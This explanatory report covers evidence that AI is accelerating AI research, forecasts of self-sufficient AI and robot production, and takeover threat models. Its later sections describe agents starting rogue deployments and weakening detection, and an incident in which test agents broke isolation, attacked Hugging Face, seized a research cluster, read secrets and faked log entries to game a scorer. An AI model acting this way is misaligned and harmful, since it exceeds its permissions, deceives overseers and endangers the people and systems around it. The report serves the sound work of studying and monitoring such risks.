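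METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Readers can see that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about why. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

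The causes of the speed-up matter because a new training method might give a single boost, while help from AI could grow as the AI improves. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Globaia reports that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and METR may have missed some. A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, since partial automation can double the pace even if each further improvement takes longer to find.

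### Faster coding, faster researchers and faster progress

AI can make coding ten times as fast while barely changing how quickly a company's models improve. Suppose a researcher's project takes 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours instead of 100, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so the researcher would be only twice as fast.

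Researchers also need chips for experiments. If chips and researchers matter equally, and the number of chips stays the same, the speed of research on algorithms rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest. The table shows the example at each step, with 1 as the speed without AI.

| What AI does | Researchers | Research on algorithms | Overall progress |
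|---|---|---|---|
| Makes coding ten times as fast | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Makes coding instant | 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Doubles overall progress | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made research on algorithms two to three times as fast, and researchers four to nine times as fast. Cotra suggests researchers may now be closer to ten times as fast, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. AI therefore has to help more and more to keep progress at twice its old pace.

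Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is also very uncertain, since it depends on how much chips limit research.

If projects still needed the same mix of work, faster coding alone could not produce a ninefold gain. Even if coding were instant, AI would have to make the other half of the 100-hour project four and a half times as fast. Either AI already helps a great deal with choosing and interpreting experiments, or it has contributed less than a ninefold gain to the doubling, or researchers now write much more code for each idea.

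Anthropic's data show that the mix of work has changed. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. This would be impossible if every project still needed the same amounts of coding and other work. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, making it instant would let them finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code.

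Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used these figures to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In his simplest model, eight times as much code combined with the same amount of other work produces √8, or 2.83, times as much research. The estimate hardly changes if extra code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, coding must have become much faster for researchers to produce so much code, but each extra line adds less to research, and the two effects nearly cancel.

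Kwa then applied a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that accounts for the limited supply of computing power. By this formula, the 2.83 corresponds to research and development that is 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research and development would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is higher largely because she also counts progress from larger training runs, which AI researchers do not speed up.

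The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on a researcher speed-up of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thought the eightfold rise might represent only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would make researchers about 1.6 times as fast in Kwa's simplest model.

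Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's method gives a less precise estimate for this rise than for the earlier eightfold one, because the two effects no longer cancel. With the same range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, the eightfold rise implies that researchers are between 2.7 and 2.9 times as fast, while a 45-fold rise implies about 4 to 12 times.

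### How well AI does research by itself

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found but the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence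 of whether they could invent one.

Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

These tests are compatible with a doubled pace of research at Anthropic, where people choose most of the goals and can discard bad results before they do any harm. An AI that implements an idea in an hour is very useful to a researcher with good ideas. But one training method and two research questions are a small sample, and by October Anthropic had newer models than the ones tested.

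On Cotra's ladder, this evidence puts AI research roughly at adequacy, the point at which AI could make some progress without any human researchers. Fifteen per cent of a human advance counts as some progress, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer, and an AI working alone would have to do both. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

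Parity is further away. It arrives when losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the human researchers. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, losing it would return the company to roughly its old pace, or slightly below that if researchers were out of practice and the easy ideas were used up. AI would pass parity once it could do research alone faster than the company's researchers could without it. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest the models tested were well short of that.

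The 12-fold gain that staff report and the share of work that Claude leads both describe AI working with people, so neither could show that AI had reached parity. If supervisors caught one fatal mistake in every project, Claude could lead 90 per cent of the projects, yet all of those would fail without supervision.

A direct test would compare researchers working without AI to AI agents working without people. Each group would get the same starting model, the same chips and several months to improve the model, and would choose its own experiments. Outside judges would have to check the results, since the models in Epoch AI's experiment exaggerated theirs. If the agents repeatedly won across the main parts of AI research, that would be strong evidence of parity. A company might be unwilling to spare the staff and chips, but it could run a smaller version of Epoch AI's test using dozens of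 its own unpublished discoveries. An interruption to the AI service would only test how much people depend on it, not how the AI would manage without them.

### The risk reports and the threshold for acceleration

METR has reviewed the claims about automated research in two of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. It thought the evidence in the report itself was inadequate.

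One problem was a small staff survey with coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation. AI might speed up research substantially while people still did part of it, and that could also be dangerous.

Anthropic wrote in its public report for August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up of more than two times plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

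METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted material, thought the published findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

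Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic therefore has not said that AI had already doubled its pace, although METR's estimate makes that plausible.

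If the July models had crossed the threshold, the announcement came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months. A warning based on the speed of research becomes less useful as research gets faster, unless the company can also measure and report that speed more quickly.

### Measuring whether people can keep up

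Benchmark scores are becoming a weaker guide to research ability. Anthropic's models now solve so many of its benchmark tasks that the scores have less room to rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on publicly available models.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who worked at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes measuring what happens inside AI companies as well. It suggests tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, what AI systems have permission to do, and how much research spending goes on capital instead of labour. It also suggests that companies record when AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and when it tries to subvert its supervisors.

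No single measure would be enough. For example, if a company used AI for more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI-written research, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Officials might then also see some of the kinds of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

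Chan and colleagues are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check results, and AI agents leave detailed records of their work that people can audit. But agents also produce more code and experiments than people can review. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes, and a company with fewer researchers has fewer people to notice those mistakes.

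Safety research may also speed up less than other research. Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure than capability, particularly if an AI hides its misbehaviour. Suppose a dangerous model is a year away and the work needed to make it safe would also take a year. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research and leaves safety research unchanged, the model will arrive after six months with the safety work half done.

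Companies could check for this by comparing how much AI helps each kind of research and how much computing power each receives. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research. Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through, before METR reached any conclusion.

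## Self-sufficient AI and the time needed to automate production

The speed-up at Anthropic is in AI research. People still run the mines, chip factories and power stations that AI depends on, and to manage without people, an AI would have to automate those too. In early 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, it and its machines could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely. She wanted a milestone harder to water down than "artificial general intelligence", which some people thought had already arrived.

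To survive, a self-sufficient AI would need robots to repair the power grid and the data centres. To grow, it could start by shrinking its models so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually, though, its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. If people still maintained the power stations by hand and there were few robots, even an AI with the skills to do all this might not be able to build enough robots to replace those people before the power failed.

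### Extinction and control

An AI would need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive, but not to take over. If it killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, it would lose its power supply and destroy itself. An AI that only seized control could keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while people still did essential physical jobs. In Christiano's 2026 scenario, for example, AI takes over from inside an AI company without automated production.

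Workers have some power over an AI that depends on them, since they could cut off its electricity. But they would have to know that the AI had taken control and agree to act. In the Sable story, people think the AI is curing a plague, and in AI 2027, officials trust the AI's advice. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She thinks the concept of self-sufficiency is more useful for spotting an early takeover attempt, because an AI that tried to take over soon would have to work towards self-sufficiency, and people could watch for signs of this.

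### Why Cotra expects production to follow research

In her Planned Obsolescence post on the six stages, Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy, when AI can keep it going alone, within a couple of years. Parity, when losing the AI would hurt the research more than losing the people, might take another couple of years. At that point, AI would in effect supply millions of researchers working on AI, compared with thousands of people today. She expects this to bring supremacy, when people only slow the research down, within one more year, or by about 2031.

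The resulting AI would need less data to learn than today's systems. It would then automate production as it learned robot control, mining, electrical engineering and chip-making. The remaining work would mainly be deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Cotra also doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their own work as they can, and they could buy or replace suppliers that moved too slowly.

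Cotra gives self-sufficient AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by about 2036, which would leave roughly five years between research supremacy and machines that can run production alone. Most of the disagreement about her forecast concerns those five years.

### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks automating production will take much longer. In Cotra and Lee's 2026 debate in *Asterisk*, he gave a median estimate of about 50 years for self-sufficient AI. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20 per cent.

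Lee's scepticism comes partly from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins held them back. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human body, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap and reliable ones would take 10 to 20 years.

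He doesn't think anyone is close to building that first robot, partly because of the hands. A human hand has a vast number of touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is hard. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, added an argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't even have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

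Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives some evidence for this in AI Frontiers. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Since the late 1940s, people have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms. A competent mind can evidently do skilled work with poor hands, although remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not go. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

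His point about repairs is harder to answer. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But if the robot wore out after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000 in wages. Better AI could diagnose the fault and perhaps design a better motor, but a person or machine would still have to make and fit the part.

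Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip factory. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so it would be profitable to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there. She adds that AI might also become good enough at learning to work from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

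Lee's thought experiment is a better objection to fast extinction scenarios than to Cotra's ten-year forecast, because over ten years AI could work beside the experts and learn from them. An AI that killed everyone within a year of becoming dangerous would have had much less time to learn from them.

Lee and Cotra disagree about whether machines will do all the odd physical jobs, such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings to connect cables and fixing whatever breaks at a mine in Chile. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of this work and people to do the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rest too, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, after years in which each program could do only one thing.

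Binder argues that a few unautomated tasks would not stop rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good argument about growth, but it does not apply if an AI kills everyone, because production would stop if people died while an essential task still needed them.

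### People with earpieces

An AI could also rely on workers who have no expertise. Cotra asked Lee about a scenario in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could completely replace people, though he hoped nobody would accept it. The special economic zones in AI 2027 work similarly, and Kokotajlo says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the AI could hire people who know nothing about construction.

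Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people this would take. Cotra thought millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them. Lee thought they would need far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs are spread around the world and a worker in one place cannot fix a machine in another. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people.

The number of people AI production still needs matters because an AI could perhaps coerce or recruit a few thousand people in secret, but not tens of millions. It might not need to if it controlled their employers or governments. Cotra wants someone to map every stage of AI production, count the people still needed, and track how that number falls.

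### How fast robot production is growing

Both would watch the production of humanoid robots over the next few years. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

If the world makes 10,000 humanoid robots a year and needs to make 100 million, production must grow 10,000-fold, which takes 13.3 doublings. That would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or less than seven years at two.

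The world has already passed the starting point of this example. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, close to 300 per cent more than a year earlier, or almost two doublings. Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives Counterpoint's third-quarter figure as more than 16,000. At that pace, shipments would total about 64,000 a year, and reaching 100 million would take 10.6 more doublings.

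It will be hard to keep doubling humanoid production twice a year. Denain and Rivière note that most buyers currently want humanoids for research or marketing, so demand could dry up unless the robots become useful. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's current supply of reducers would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, only three doublings from today's production. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

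If production doubled twice a year from its third-quarter pace, it would reach nearly 28 million a year by the end of 2030. At one doubling a year, it would reach about 1.3 million. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million plausible if demand explodes at the end of 2027. That implies about one and a half doublings a year, similar to the growth in American fighter-plane production during the Second World War. At that rate, production would reach 100 million a year in about 2033.

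The number of working robots also depends on how long they last. If factories made 100 million a year and each robot lasted ten years, the world would eventually have a billion. If each lasted a week, it would never have more than about two million. The difference is about 520-fold, or nine doublings, so durability could matter as much as the pace of production. AgiBot, the largest maker, told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a working prototype was an entirely separate challenge from setting up supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance.

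An AI might need far fewer than 100 million robots a year. Cotra speaks of millions in total, and that many could exist in the early 2030s on Denain and Rivière's figures if the robots are durable. But TechNode reported in *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) that Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. An AI built by an American company would need either access to Chinese factories or several years to build an industry elsewhere.

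### The industrial explosion

These projections assume that people build the factories. If robots built them instead, the physical feedback loop could run without human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion" in their 2025 essay of the same name.

Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases in Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots build more robots without human help. In the third, manufacturing places individual atoms precisely. They also discuss the case that the economy could eventually double every week, and how far natural resources would limit this growth.

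Binder has worked out the speed of the second phase in the most detail. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If the economy could manufacture its own workers, it could put nearly all its output into growing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a fuller version of the calculation from Binder's AI Frontiers article and, like the article, assumes no new technology. The table combines results from both.

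| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories run as intensively as in a national emergency | 10 to 11 months |
| People consume half of all output | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep their present hours | Just over two years |

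These rates apply to an economy already set up to grow, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity production would take about four years to double after AI became able to do all human work, and another two to double again. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

The number of robots could grow faster as technology improved. Davidson and Hadshar think it would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling took a year. Ten doublings would then take about two years if the growth rate doubled after each one, or seven and a half years if it doubled only after every fifth.

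A reader of their essay pointed out that energy limits how fast an economy can double. A solar panel has to run for some time before it has produced as much energy as it took to make. If that took six months, a solar-powered economy could not double in less than about four months, even if it spent all its energy on making more panels.

Minerals are a weaker constraint. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, so Binder expects a switch to electricity. Governments could forbid the expansion, but any country that allowed it would soon be far richer, and a country two years ahead would produce four times as much.

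Chips may be the main bottleneck. A reader of Binder's work objected that advanced chips are extremely complex to make and new capacity takes a long time to build, so money might not be enough to double production every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the machinery a growing economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delays by investing more in advance. But he acknowledged that the problem might not show up in his data, because they group chipmaking with a broader industry. This is a serious gap for a self-sufficient AI, because an economy with plenty of steel and robots but few new chips could not run many more copies of it.

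Binder's calculation also starts after AI can do all human work, so it cannot settle Cotra and Lee's disagreement about when that will happen. One person who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, though the work does show that an AI waiting for robots would probably have to wait several years.

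### Routes that skip the robots

An AI might become self-sufficient without waiting for millions of robots. Cotra describes an alternative in which a superintelligence in a data centre directs people and robots in laboratory experiments until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Eventually AI might run on microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Cotra finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability.

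The best evidence that this is possible comes from living things, as it does for Yudkowsky's molecular machines. Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles every few weeks and algae every few hours, using little more than sunlight and water.

But algae only make more algae, and to keep an AI running, engineered organisms would have to make and power computer chips or do the computing themselves. Nobody has built anything close to either. Lee draws a comparison with aircraft, which outdo birds in some respects, though engineers are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a real one. He accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

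Engineering a disease would be much easier than building a replacement for all of industry. AI could therefore become able to kill most people long before it could keep itself running without them. An AI that understood this would have a reason to wait, but one that overestimated what its machines could do might attack too early.

### Years of technology in a single year

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than any human could invent new physical technology. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by how much AI would speed up progress in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, each calendar year would then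 bring.

| View | Progress in physical technology after 2028 |
|---|---|
| No takeoff | Slightly faster than before, or no faster because AI only makes up for ideas getting harder to find |
| "Slow" takeoff | Accelerates as AI and robots automate production, and transforms the world within years |
| Fast takeoff | Little change for some months while AI improves itself, then centuries of progress in months, weeks or days |

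Cotra suspects that many people who now expect very capable AI within a few years are unworried because they hold the first view. They agree with the pessimists about when such AI will arrive but expect it to change the physical world much more slowly than the pessimists do.

The pace of progress also determines how much a lead matters. If each calendar year brings one year of progress, a company or country six months ahead has technology six months better than its rival's. At 10 years of progress a year, the same lead amounts to five years. At 400, it amounts to two centuries, which would probably be enough to defeat everyone else. A short pause also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Cotra suggests that slowing down could give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

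The fastest version requires AI to speed up physical experiments as well as thinking. As with faster coding at Anthropic, the work that AI does not speed up limits overall progress. For research to make 100 years of progress in one year, the physical work in a project could take at most a hundredth of the time the whole project takes now. For the same progress in a month, it would have to take less than a thousandth. AI could replace some experiments with simulations, choose the rest more carefully and run many at once. But running many at once would require a lot of laboratory equipment, and people or robots to operate it.

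## Christiano's 2026 scenario of a takeover from inside an AI company

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had argued the gradual side against Yudkowsky, described a takeover that could happen within a year, long before robots could run the economy. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

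Christiano first gave the warning in a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thought the chance of this within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

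A week later he told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within twelve months was about one in three if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of a takeover in that time looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He thought the risk would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers went at full speed without precautions. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply at least a 30 per cent chance that one built within the twelve months would take over before they ended.

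The figures are Christiano's personal judgments, not the output of a model, and they are far from his earlier ones. In 2023 he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040, according to the episode description for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* (2023). He changed his view because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Futures Project used the same METR estimate for its November forecasts, so its agreement with Christiano is not independent support.

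Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company discovered its models were dangerous and slowed down, a rival country could steal the methods and carry on. He thinks better security would take at least months and possibly six to twelve, as long as the period that worries him most. In the lectures he went further and said companies should not train bigger, smarter models for now. He admitted that few people share his view.

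### From automated research to control of a government

The scenario begins with the software feedback loop. Christiano told Patel that it was urgent to find out whether the world was three, six or twelve months from AI that could overthrow a government.

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises what could follow. A group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of copies, each more capable than a person, take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the American government.

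Ajeya Cotra had described the middle of this process in more detail in August, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Agents first set up a "rogue deployment", running inside the company without anyone's knowledge or permission. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. The company keeps giving them chips and more of its work, until they control how it builds its next AI. Ordinary testing might not reveal any of this. Christiano pointed out in Toronto that AI systems can already recognise when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour.

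Christiano also explained why a government might fail to respond. He expects that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If officials tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

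The table sets out what each step would require.

| Step | Robots or automated factories | What the AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | None | Chips, electricity and permission to run experiments |
| Agents gain control of the company | None | Managers who keep giving them work and access |
| Copies spread through computing infrastructure | None | Crews who keep data centres and power stations running |
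| The government loses power | None if officials and soldiers obey or stand down | Allies, or opponents who cannot agree on what to do |

The AI would still be far from self-sufficient at the end, so it would have to keep people working for it.

The number of copies depends on how far the first step has gone. Eth and Davidson expected a leading company's chips to run many millions of copies within a few years. Going from ten million to ten billion on the same chips would take a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about ten doublings. So billions of copies would require either a software explosion that was already well advanced or control of a large share of everyone else's chips.

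### The break-in at Hugging Face

Häggström compares the escape in this scenario to a July 2026 incident, but on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. It ran tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each was supposed to work in isolation.

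About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

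Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got the flags, so the attack did not improve their scores.

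The agents were therefore trying to pass a test rather than to gain power, but they behaved in ways that would also help a takeover. They divided up the work, followed coordinators and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway, though some refused. About 7 per cent of the agent records the investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These entries were all small tests, and the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people.

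OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. They do not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests.

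By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored at OpenAI.

### Whether the warning changed anything

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble almost eight weeks before it stopped the tests. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the message board, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service that hosted the board. The security team closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages. The tests resumed,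 and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

Each time, people noticed part of the problem and treated it as an ordinary fault. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. If AI could go from its present level to overthrowing a government in six months, an eight-week delay would use up nearly a third of that time.

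OpenAI changed much more after the break-in. It paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release, moved staff to security and safety, and delayed its Astra model. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

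The pause was too short to change the industry's direction. In November, Christiano was still warning about intruders at both OpenAI and Anthropic. By the start of December, OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available to the public. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that they could contain groups of agents, and that researchers did not think better security alone would prevent another incident.

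The public learned of other warnings late. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to communicate. OpenAI had apparently known about this for months before it became public.

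If the Hugging Face attack in July counts as the first appearance of clearly dangerous AI, Christiano's timeline of six to twelve months from November would give a warning window of ten to sixteen months. People have already used some of that time to improve monitoring. But Cotra fears there may not be another warning as clear. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

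### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

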